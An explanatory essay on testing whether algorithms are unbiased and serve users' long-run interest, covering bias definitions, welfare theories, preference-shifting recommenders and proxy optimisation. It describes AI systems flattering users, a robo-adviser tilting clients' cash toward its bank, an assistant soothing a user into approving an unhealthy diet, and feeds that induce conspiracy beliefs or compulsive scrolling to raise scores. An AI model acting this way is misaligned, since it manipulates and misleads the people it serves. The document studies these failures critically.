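# Can Algorithms Be Shown to Be Unbiased and to Serve a Person's Long-Run Interest?

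## What "unbiased" and "in a person's long-run interest" mean

A decision system is software that chooses, ranks, recommends or advises for or about a person. Examples include a credit score, a social network's feed, a program that sorts job applications, and a chatbot when someone asks it whether to take a job abroad. These systems appeal partly because people hope they will lack the failings of human advisers, such as fatigue and personal conflicts of interest. Showing that a given system is unbiased, and that people who follow it for years end up better off, requires evidence for a specific claim. "Unbiased" and "better off" can each mean several things, and in practice a system can meet one meaning without meeting another.

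Take an assistant in a bank's app that picks a savings plan. A customer of 35 has $10,000 to put away until retirement. The assistant can place it in a cash account, in an index fund (a fund that simply holds the whole market) charging 0.2% a year, or in the bank's own fund, which holds much the same shares and charges 1.2%. If shares return 5% a year before charges, the $10,000 grows in thirty years to about $40,800 in the index fund and about $30,600 in the bank's. The bank advertises the assistant as unbiased and built for its customers' future, which could mean any of these:

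- The assistant treats groups of people alike. It has no group bias, meaning no difference in how it treats groups that the task does not justify.
- It puts the customer before the bank. It has no partiality, meaning no tilt towards its owner, a seller or a sponsor at the customer's expense.
- It leaves the customer better off years later.

None of them implies another. If the assistant puts everybody in the bank's own fund, women and men, old customers and recent immigrants all get the same advice. There is no group bias, but each customer ends up with a quarter less than the index fund would have given. Suppose instead that the assistant is run by a charity that earns nothing from any plan, and that its developers trained it on the records of human advisers who for decades had steered women towards cash. The assistant now does the same, so a woman retires with far less than a man with the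 same salary and retirement date, even though nobody profits from the advice and the assistant is therefore not partial.

A system can also be both partial and group-biased and still do its users good. Many people who open a savings app had saved nothing before. An assistant that puts the men in an expensive fund and the women in a cash account on which the bank makes a large margin may still leave nearly all of them richer at 65 than they would have been without it. Conversely, an assistant might favour nobody and treat everyone alike, but ask each customer how much pay they would like to give up this year and take the answer at face value. Thirty years later, many of those customers could have too little to live on.

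A US regulator has brought a case similar to the example of the bank's expensive fund. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) press release *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) announced charges against three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab over a robo-adviser, software that builds and runs an investment portfolio. According to the SEC, the companies did not disclose that they were allocating clients' money in a way that their own analyses showed to be less profitable for those clients under most market conditions. The charges concerned cash, which made up between 6% and 29.4% of a client's assets in each model portfolio. Financial Advisor's *Schwab to Pay $187M to Robo-Advisor Clients Over Hidden Fees* reports that, according to the SEC, Schwab had set that share in advance based on what its affiliated bank would earn. The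 subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the charges, according to Insurance Journal's *Charles Schwab Subsidiaries to Pay $187 Million to Settle SEC Charges* (2022).

The charge concerned disclosure, not the tilt itself, but the arrangement shows why each claim needs its own test. The cash share depended on the model portfolio, so an auditor who compared a man and a woman in the same portfolio would have found no difference between their cash shares.

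Different fields study different parts of the question. Fairness researchers in computer science and philosophy study differences between groups. Economists of self-control study people who make choices they later regret, with saving too little as a standard example. Researchers on recommender systems, the programs that select posts, films or products for each user, have tried to consider these concerns together. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), researchers from universities and from companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, treat fairness and well-being as separate frames that overlap considerably. Chatbot developers took up the question more recently, as people began to bring chatbots their personal problems. OpenAI has rolled back updates that made its models flatter users too much. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite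 these rollbacks in *Position*, where they ask providers to offer at least one optional mode built for users' long-term well-being.

### Three senses of "bias"

Much of the disagreement over biased algorithms is about what "biased" means. Danks and London (2017) complained in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that some people use the word as a neutral description and others as a criticism. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) said that AI researchers and scholars who study AI as a social phenomenon were still talking past one another.

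Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard, so whether something is biased depends on which standard is used. In the figures they use, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both numbers deviate from women's share of the population. The percentages alone don't show whether either deviation indicates an injustice, because that depends on a moral standard and on how people enter those professions.

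In statistics, bias is error in one direction. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) contrast it with random error, which may distort any single result but balances out on average. The savings assistant's pension forecasts are noisy if they are $100 a month too high about as often as they are $100 too low, but biased if they are always $100 too high, even when the error is identical for every customer. Engineers sometimes want a slightly biased estimator because its estimates can vary much less when data are scarce, and Danks and London count that as a good reason to use it.

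In the newspaper sense, bias is an unjustified difference between groups. An assistant that recommends cash to people of 64 and shares to people of 25 has a good reason to treat them differently, since the older customers need their money soon. No such reason justifies recommending cash to women and shares to men with the same finances. Schwartz and colleagues describe two kinds of discrimination in US law: treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and applying a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harms a group. An assistant that is never given a customer's sex could still do the second. Which differences count as bias depends on the measure of fairness, and reasonable measures can contradict one another.

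The statistical and moral standards can also conflict. Danks and London describe a system that helps to allocate health care and so shapes the future population it will serve. Training it on accurate data would perpetuate an unjust status quo, so its developers might deliberately use data that reflect the distribution they think is right. They would be making the system statistically biased in order to make it morally unbiased, so calling it "biased" without naming the standard would tell the reader almost nothing.

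Partiality is what people mean when they call a referee biased. An algorithm is not partial merely because its operator makes money. Stray and colleagues observe that recommender systems have to serve users, makers of content, the platform and people outside it all at once, and every such system must be useful to its operator in some way. A tilt toward the operator matters if it leaves the user worse off. If the bank's own fund were the cheapest on the market, recommending it would be good advice.

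### Better off when, and compared with what

A person's long-run interest is what makes their life go better over years, as opposed to what they choose or enjoy at the moment. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go better. Anderson and colleagues don't commit to a theory, but use a working definition of well-being as how far an interaction supports someone's functioning and life outcomes over a longer horizon, rather than their mood. For example, a hard training session can be good for an athlete even though it hurts, and a smoker may enjoy a cigarette but despise the habit.

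Long-horizon outcomes include less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs, which can appear days, weeks or longer after a conversation. A few weeks may be long enough to judge advice about a quarrel with a sister, but is far too short for advice about a pension. Anyone claiming a long-run benefit therefore has to specify the time horizon.

A claim that an assistant serves a person's long-run interest also needs a comparison, which advertisers usually leave out. The customer in the bank's fund has $10,200 less than she would have had in the index fund, but far more than if she had spent the money at 35. Whether the assistant served her depends on whether the alternative was a better assistant, a human adviser or no advice.

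Few developers can wait thirty years to learn whether an algorithm served a person's long-run interest, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that interest. On many platforms the proxy is engagement, meaning countable use such as clicks, time spent and return visits.

### Reliability and verification

Calling a system *reliably* unbiased means claiming that it will be unbiased for people and on days that nobody has tested yet. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that NIST is now revising, follows an international standard in defining reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness further requires that the system keep performing well across varied circumstances, including uses that nobody anticipated.

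Suppose the savings assistant did well in tests with salaried employees between 30 and 50. Then a freelance musician with an irregular income signs up, or interest rates climb from 1% to 5% and the old advice about cash no longer fits. Danks and London use the term "transfer context bias" for the problems that arise when people use a system outside the setting it was meant for. Their examples are a self-driving car built for American roads but used in Britain, and a health-care system moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic.

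The software may change too. A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, and a good result for the old model is then only weak evidence about the new one. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues ask providers to rerun the same well-being evaluations after every major update.

Here, verification means evidence strong enough to rely on a stated claim about a system, within stated limits. Formal proof is one case. A programmer might prove that the assistant never reads the field recording a customer's sex. That would be useful to know, but the assistant might still infer sex from shopping habits. NIST uses a related term, validation, which it ties to objective evidence about a specific intended use. Schwartz and colleagues likewise hold that an AI system's trustworthiness depends partly on whether it "does what is claimed".

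Whoever writes the claim therefore has to make it specific enough to check. Nobody can check "our assistant is unbiased". The bank could instead claim that from January to June 2026, version 4 of the assistant recommended the index fund to women and to men aged 25 to 60, with equal incomes and retirement dates, at rates no more than two percentage points apart. An outsider with the records could disprove this claim if it were false. If the bank leaves out the measure, it can pick whichever comparison makes it look best once the results are in. If it leaves out the population, readers will assume that a result about salaried customers applies to everybody. If it leaves out the version, the claim may rest on tests of software that the bank has since retired, and if it leaves out the time span, the bank can answer every bad year by promising that the benefit will come later. The two-point limit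 is a choice. NIST leaves thresholds of this kind to human judgement, and a reader may think two points too many.

Long-run claims are hard to test under this scheme. Version 4 runs for six months, but the pension takes thirty years. At that pace, the bank will be on about version 64 by the time anyone can measure how version 4's customers fared. Evidence that a system on sale today has long-run benefits will therefore nearly always include an inference, either from an older version to the current one or from early signs to late outcomes. An auditor has to examine that inference as closely as the data.

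### The units in which the evidence comes

A selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given outcome. If the assistant recommends the index fund to 300 of 500 women and 400 of 500 men, the rates are 60% and 80%, and the women's rate is three-quarters of the men's. Under the US federal hiring guidelines that Schwartz and colleagues quoted in 2022, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

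A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed by a method that captures the true value in a set share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For the twenty-point gap just described, the interval runs from about 14.5 to 25.5 points. With the same two rates but only 50 women and 50 men, it would run from 2.5 to 37.5 points, a range that includes both trivial and very serious gaps.

A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance. The bank might give half its new customers the assistant and the other half a plain list of funds. If the halves later differ by more than luck would produce, the difference is due to the assistant and not to the sort of person who likes using one.

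An effect size in standard deviations is the difference between two average outcomes divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ. If customers with the assistant have saved $9,000 on average after five years, the others have saved $8,000, and the standard deviation is $10,000, the effect is 0.1. This unit is useful for outcomes with no natural scale, such as life satisfaction. It also separates the size of an effect from the certainty that the effect exists, which matters because a large enough trial will detect a difference too small for anybody to care about. Schwartz and colleagues reported that, as of 2022, the U.S. federal circuit courts were split over whether a plaintiff must show that a disparity matters in practice as well as that it is statistically significant.

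## Arguments about what a person's long-run interest is

A bank can report exactly how much its customers have saved after five years, but that figure does not measure whether they are living better. A tester needs some view of what "better" means before choosing what to measure, because the same assistant can pass a test based on one account of welfare and fail a test based on another.

### Four accounts of welfare

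Hedonists hold that a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in their life. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that longer and more intense pleasures count for more. A tester who agreed with him would repeatedly ask a system's users how they felt, over many years, and add up the answers.

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. Someone plugged into it for life would have the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, without knowing that they were plugged in. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. A chatbot that keeps a bad novelist convinced of her genius does something similar on a smaller scale, and her mood reports would show nothing wrong. Hedonists reply that people who chase pleasure directly get less of it than people who care about novels or games for their own sake, so hedonism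 can itself explain why we value real achievement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, it is bad method to dismiss hedonism after only briefly considering the machine.

Desire theorists say that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The novelist wants to write a great book, not to feel as if she had, so the machine doesn't satisfy that desire. A tester would record what users wanted and check whether it came about. But simply counting satisfied desires can be misleading. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. The drug is free and always available, and going without it hurts. Someone who starts taking it will have one more satisfied desire every day for life, but that doesn't seem like a reason to start. An app that creates a craving and then feeds it would also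 add to the number of satisfied desires.

One way to repair the desire theory is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. A survey that asks people how satisfied they are with their lives comes close to measuring how well those desires are met. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, argues in a working paper that life-satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from this kind of desire theory.

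But people can also have desires about their whole lives without knowing the alternatives. The Stanford entry describes an orphan who began training as a monk when he was very young and is now offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what either job would be like, so he stays, though he might have been better off as a cook. Cases like his lead many philosophers to the informed-desire account, on which the best life for someone is the one they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. A tester can apply this account by informing people and seeing whether they change their minds. If most savers leave the bank's own fund once they have seen what its charge costs over thirty years, their original choice was poor evidence of their interest.

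Objective-list theorists hold that goods such as knowledge and friendship benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A tester who accepted this view would count the friends an algorithm's users had, check their health and examine what they had learned. Critics call such lists élitist. Some theorists reply with a hybrid view, in which the listed goods benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. Others add autonomy to the list. A person can also believe that knowledge is good for people without believing it should be forced on them, because a theory of welfare doesn't directly imply anything about when interference is right.

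### The fully informed adviser

Of the four, the informed-desire account looks the most useful for judging an advisory system, because it respects what the person cares about and still allows for mistakes. But it has a serious problem. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, both doubted that a fully informed version of a person could judge what is good for that person.

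To compare the monastery with the kitchen, the monk's adviser must know each life from the inside. If she lives them one after the other and keeps her memories, her second life is not the one the monk would lead. She prays remembering restaurants, whereas he has known only prayer, and that is part of what his life is like. If she forgets each life before the next, she can judge each from the inside, but her verdicts may differ, and she has no further standpoint from which to decide between them. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reconstructs Sobel's argument in these two versions. According to Murphy's *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999), Sobel's central point is that the limits on our knowledge help shape how we value things at all. An adviser without those limits may therefore no longer value things as we do.

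Rosati's examples are choices between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Each path would give the chooser different loves and aversions, so she is also choosing which person to become. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, explains that this is harder than choosing an ice cream because eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change one's tastes, whereas a life of attention to others cultivates sensibilities that a life of obtuseness stifles. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer either. Rosati also argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Someone without empathy, who freely tells her friends their faults, may not care what an empathetic version of herself would recommend.

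Sobel and Rosati both object to an adviser who knows everything about the options. Norlin replies that the adviser could know less. If "informed" means knowing what the person herself is capable of knowing, becoming informed need not turn her into a different person, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept this version. Gwern objects that Sobel's argument depends on an adviser who never errs, and that no moral theory could meet that standard.

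Sobel still saw a point in informing people. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) he answered the philosopher David Enoch, who had argued that someone who thinks desires *create* value has no reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. Enoch compared informing desires to putting a fresh battery in a watch, which we do because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. Sobel replied that information shows a person what the option she is considering would really be like. Careful ice-cream tasters clean their palates between flavours for the same reason, and they don't have to know in advance which flavour they will prefer.

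The reply is a good defense of the method for a saver comparing two funds, because explaining the fees to her doesn't change her values. It is a much weaker defense for someone who asks a chatbot whether to enter a monastery.

### Whether choices reveal a true preference

Economists have mostly treated people's choices as evidence of their preferences, and satisfied preferences as welfare, rather than appealing to an imaginary adviser. They came to this view because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas anybody can observe what people choose. But choices are inconsistent. Suppose a customer takes whichever fund an app lists first. If the app lists the index fund first on Monday and the bank's fund first on Tuesday, her choices favour a different fund each day.

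Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a cautious rule for such cases. One option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. This rule can't rank the funds for the customer who follows the order of the list, since she sometimes chooses each fund over the other. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard some choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options, which can allow the rule to rank more of them. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left, sees no car and steps in front of one coming from the right. His choice to step out doesn't show that he preferred to be hit. Similarly, if the customer believed that the 1.2% was a single payment and not an annual charge, a tester could drop the choices she made under that belief and keep the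 others.

Robert Sugden thinks that economists who correct for errors in this way often assume, without showing it, that a consistent preference lies beneath the errors. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux consider a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit does. Many behavioural economists would say that the customer has a true preference and that the display interferes with it. But even with perfect reasoning, attention and self-control, and otherwise the same psychology, he might still want whatever caught his eye first. Wanting the nearer dessert involves no logical mistake or false belief, so removing his mistakes need not uncover a consistent preference between cake and fruit.

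This objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which doesn't require a hidden preference, than against the wider habit of calling a choice an error because the analyst dislikes it. The man in the road and the woman who misread the charge were wrong about facts that a tester can check, but no such fact shows that the cafeteria customer "really" wants fruit.

Computer scientists meet the same problem when they try to infer a person's goals from behaviour. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) doubt that a person has a single "true reward function", their term for a complete scoring of outcomes by what she really wants. Even if she had one, they argue, finding it would require either an accurate model of all her biases or a way to put her into a state where she had none. A program that assumes people are roughly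 rational may infer from a weak chess player's moves that he is trying to lose. The moves fit that goal and a poor attempt to win equally well, so behaviour alone cannot show which goal he has.

### As judged by themselves, but when?

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave designers a standard that seems to avoid these disputes. A nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level or enrolling employees in a pension by default, should make people better off "as judged by themselves", not by the designer's idea of a good life. This standard is hard to apply to Sugden's cafeteria customer, because his judgement depends on how the food is displayed. It is even harder to apply when a person's judgement changes over time.

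Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food, so the assistant has conflicting instructions from the same person. In a second version, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat well. She ends up content with her diet and approves of how the assistant treated her, but she would have been horrified when she first asked for help. Her judgment of the assistant therefore depends on whether she is asked before or after it influenced her.

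Parfit worried about this problem before such assistants existed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Knowing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, Parfit thought she might reasonably see herself as bound to the young man, and the older man as unable to release her from the promise.

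Parfit also supplied a case against favouring the earlier judgement, which Carroll and colleagues adapt. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, and once he is one he will hate it. An assistant that followed his first judgement would push him into poetry and keep him there.

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that sometimes a person cannot make a well-founded judgement beforehand. Having a first child, she argued, may teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, including by reading about parenthood or asking parents. It may also change what they care about most, so judging the choice afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the person may by then have different priorities. If parents are mostly glad they had children and the childless are mostly glad they did not, a chatbot that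 steered everyone towards having children and one that steered everyone away could both get excellent ratings ten years later. Paul and Sunstein discussed this problem for nudges in a 2019 paper whose title borrows Thaler and Sunstein's phrase "as judged by themselves".

### Systems that change the person who judges them

Carroll and colleagues expressed these worries mathematically. Engineers often describe an automated system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads, perhaps by chance, to another state. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the largest expected total reward. In the standard version, the same reward function scores the actions at every step.

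Their version has a separate reward function for each "cognitive state" the person might be in. This state includes the person's preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they evaluate what the system does, and the system's actions can change it. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The system's designers have to choose between the person's present and future judgements only when a problem is ambiguous in this way.

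The central example is Bob, whom a recommender can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores each step of being left alone at 10 and each step of exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops exposing him, he returns to his natural state. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, because natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he would later come to like them, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he later stops believing them.

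Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, according to his preferences at that moment. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 and exposing him twice earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and exposing him each time earns 100. If each step is a day, a year of leaving him alone earns 3,650 and a year of exposing him earns 36,300, because the initial loss occurs only once and the gain recurs every day after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that adds up scores this way over a long enough period will always make the change.

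Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over many sessions come close to this objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Shortening the period helps only in some cases. A system that looks one step ahead leaves natural Bob alone, but it will also serve clickbait each time, because it doesn't account for users later losing trust in its recommendations. YouTube's engineers explored longer periods partly for that reason.

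Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment, meaning what it is for a system to act as the person wants. One adds up scores from moment to moment. Another lets Bob, as he is at the end, judge the whole history. This is worse, because even over a single step, exposure scores 100 from the Bob it creates, while leaving him alone scores 10. They suggest that training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles this objective, which would help explain why chatbots flatter.

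Letting Bob's initial self judge everything protects him if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and draws him back if he happens to recover. Under the same definition, the reluctant poet stays a poet, scoring each step of his new life at −10.

Four of the other definitions try to keep something good from these and avoid the harm.

| Definition | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
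|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can still push Derek into poetry, and cannot aim to improve on how he would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | In most of the examples the system may do nothing at all |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
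| Privileged | One version of the person, whom the designer picks | The designer has to know which version is right |

The eighth definition, which Carroll and colleagues propose, permits influence only when every version of the person that could arise would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Each of the other seven definitions can lead to a system that at least one version would consider worse than having no system. The eighth avoids this, but the only policy it permits for Bob is to leave him alone, and the same holds in many other problems where a person's possible selves disagree sharply. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that each definition either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

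Carroll and colleagues constructed toy problems to show that each failure is possible. These problems don't show how often real systems behave like this. But better data about Bob would not remove the difficulty, because Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows every version's scores and how each action will change the person.

Another example, with the same scores and transitions as Bob's case, suggests that no formula will either. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired but wants them once she is energised. Many people who want Bob left alone would want Diana nudged. A formula that receives only the scores and transitions has to treat the two cases alike, so whatever justifies treating them differently must come from outside the mathematics.

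### What remains for a tester

Carroll and colleagues are nonetheless cautiously optimistic. They point out that people help friends whose preferences change, generally in ways everyone finds acceptable, without any theory of which self has authority. When someone is about to become a parent, or to give up medicine for poetry, a friend listens and voices any worries, and most of us recognise the difference between doing that and pressuring the person to agree.

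This reply seems right about what people can do, but it applies only partly to software. A friend usually knows the person's history, earns nothing from changing his mind, and influences a few people rather than millions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that commercial pressure will often run against users' well-being. Still, the comparison shows that a tester can look for acceptable influence without first settling what would be optimal.

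One way to assess a recommender's influence is to compare how users change with how they would have changed without it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on past interactions to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift users' preferences. As a rough stand-in for having no recommender, they used one that picks items at random. A policy trained for long-run engagement scored 35% worse on their measure than a short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a policy penalised for shifting preferences. The users were simulated, and a feed of random posts would also change its readers. A large departure from the baseline is a reason to investigate a system but does not prove harm, because good teaching would also produce one.

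A tester can also look for minimum conditions on which the rival accounts agree. The customer in the bank's fund retires with $10,200 less than the index fund would have given her, so she has less to spend on anything she enjoys and less of the retirement income she wanted. She would have chosen the index fund if she had understood the charge. An objective-list theorist who counts security would also condemn the result. Her own judgment would be the same whenever she made it, provided that somebody had told her about the charge. The tester can therefore report that the assistant failed her without deciding which account of the good life is correct.

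Theories of what is good for a person can disagree about the same advice. If an assistant persuaded a 25-year-old customer to give up a year of travel and save the money, a theorist who defines her interest as pleasure might object, while one who defines it by a list of objective goods might approve. The customer herself might change her mind twice before retirement. Honest testers would report by which theory, and at what age, the advice did her good.

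The minimum also depends on which theories of welfare the tester includes. If welfare is just a count of satisfied desires, Parfit's addictive drug isn't bad for the person who takes it. So if the tester includes that theory and fails a system only when every theory counts it as harmful, a system that hooks its users will pass. Excluding the theory is a judgement about welfare, which an auditor can defend with cases like Parfit's but can't derive from the data.

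## What happens when a system optimises a proxy for welfare

Whichever account of welfare a tester prefers, the system will usually maximise a proxy, such as predicted watch time on a video site or users' ratings of a chatbot. How much welfare comes with a high score on the proxy depends on how the proxy differs from welfare and how far the system optimises the proxy.

### Picking the highest score

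Suppose the savings assistant ranks funds by how far each beat the average last year. Part of that margin reflects lasting quality, such as low charges, and the rest is luck. If quality and luck are independent, average zero across all funds and follow the same distribution, then on average each contributes half of any given margin. A fund that beat the average by 2 points therefore has an expected lasting advantage of only 1 point.

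If luck varies more than quality, quality accounts for a smaller share of the score. For bell-shaped distributions, the expected quality is the score times the variance of quality, divided by the combined variance of quality and luck. If the variance of luck is three times that of quality, a score of 2 predicts a lasting advantage of 0.5.

Searching through more funds increases the disappointment. In the equal-variance case with bell-shaped distributions, measured in standard deviations of quality, the best of ten funds will score about 2.2 on average and have a true advantage of about 1.1. The best of 1,000 will score about 4.6 and have a true advantage of about 2.3. The gap between score and true advantage roughly doubles, but the saver still gains from the wider search.

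Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose a misprint adds 100 to the score of one fund in a thousand. Among 10,000 funds, about ten will have the misprint and fill the top places. The assistant will pick the best of those ten, so searching 10,000 funds will help the saver about as much as searching ten.

In all these cases, a wrong score does not change the fund. Proxies are more dangerous when a system can raise the score by using up something the score leaves out.

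### Leaving out part of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and has to act through a robot. More of any attribute makes the person better off, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's score depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot raises it step by step as far as it can.

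Their example is a content feed whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The designer finds diversity and well-being hard to measure, so she tells the system to maximise the other two.

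At first this helps. If the system reaches 5 units of everything, its score rises from 2 to 10 and the total is 20. But it can still raise its score to about 14.1 by cutting diversity and well-being to zero. The total then falls to about 14.1 too, which is less than the feed started with.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. First, if the robot's optimisation settles at some point, every attribute missing from the score will be at its lowest possible value. Second, the loss has no limit exactly when, for any level of welfare, the set of achievable states at least that good is bounded. This means nobody can keep the person at that level while pushing some attribute towards infinity, because gains in one attribute eventually stop making up for losses in another. Optimising any incomplete score will then eventually take the person below any given level of welfare, provided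 that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the feed example, if no attribute can go below zero, the damage stops at 14.1.

The theorem assumes that the score never changes and the optimisation never ends, whereas real platforms revise their metrics and their engineers stop well short of the limit. So it doesn't show that any particular feed is past its peak, only why a tester can't tell from a rising score which side of the peak a feed is on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that a person who keeps revising the score as circumstances change can end up better off, at least in theory, even if the robot behaves as badly as the score allows.

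A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theorem about such scores. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1,000 points but takes 100 moves each time, an average of 10 points a move. If the score also gives 50 points for every move spent at a halfway stage, the system scores five times as much by staying there forever. A language app that gave a little credit for each lesson opened might end up with users who constantly open lessons and never hold a conversation. The theorem concerns one constructed example, so it shows that a small error in a score *can* be disastrous, not that it usually is.

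### When a longer session is a worse one

Engagement is a flawed proxy for welfare because people often do things they would rather not do. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, describe this as a conflict between "wants" and "shoulds". They write that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow shows that the algorithm recommends. Their source is a 2009 paper, so it is weak evidence about Netflix today.

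Their retirement example is more useful because it doesn't depend on taste in films. Workers may save more if the deductions come out of future pay rises than out of current pay. Like the cafeteria customer, they respond to how the choice is presented, so an algorithm would infer a liking for saving from records of the first arrangement but not the second.

Three of the same researchers, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, had already modelled the problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They assume a platform that aims only to make its users happy and has no interest in advertising revenue. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users, and a test for partiality would not detect it.

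In the model, a user scrolls through items one at a time. Part of her is deliberate and looks ahead, and part of her is impulsive. Four quantities determine how the session goes:

- v is the average value of an item to her deliberate side, for as long as she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
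- p is the chance that an item triggers an impulse to go on to the next one, whether or not she wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

She wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives her a net benefit of v − W. Once she has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to her but still cost her W each, and impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p) of them on average. Adding the two phases gives:

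Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.9. She wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 5. She loses 1 on each unwanted item. If p is 0.5, impulse adds one unwanted item, so she sees 11 items and ends up 4 ahead. If p is 0.9, impulse adds nine, so she sees 19 and ends up 4 behind.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user can predict a visit's overall effect on her, even though she can't control herself once it starts. If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't visit, so both her benefit and her session length are zero. With these numbers, the expected benefit is zero when p is five-sixths and a session lasts 15 items. The 19-item session in the last case therefore requires a user who fails to foresee how hard it will be to stop.

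| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | +4 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.5 | 0.923 | 14 | +5.5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | +1 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| More moreish still, cost not foreseen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

The platform can observe how many items she sees, but not p, q or her net benefit. Suppose it tests a new version of its feed on a random half of its users and finds that their sessions grow from 11 items to 14. The new version may have made those users better off, by holding their interest, or worse off, by making it harder to stop. A well-meaning engineer would adopt it either way. A bigger experiment wouldn't help, because it would only measure session length more precisely.

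If the engineer keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions lengthen to 15 items and then drop to zero because the user decides to stay away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions gives its users no net benefit. This would explain why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among its heaviest users, and why the platform could not tell from its figures that they were about to leave.

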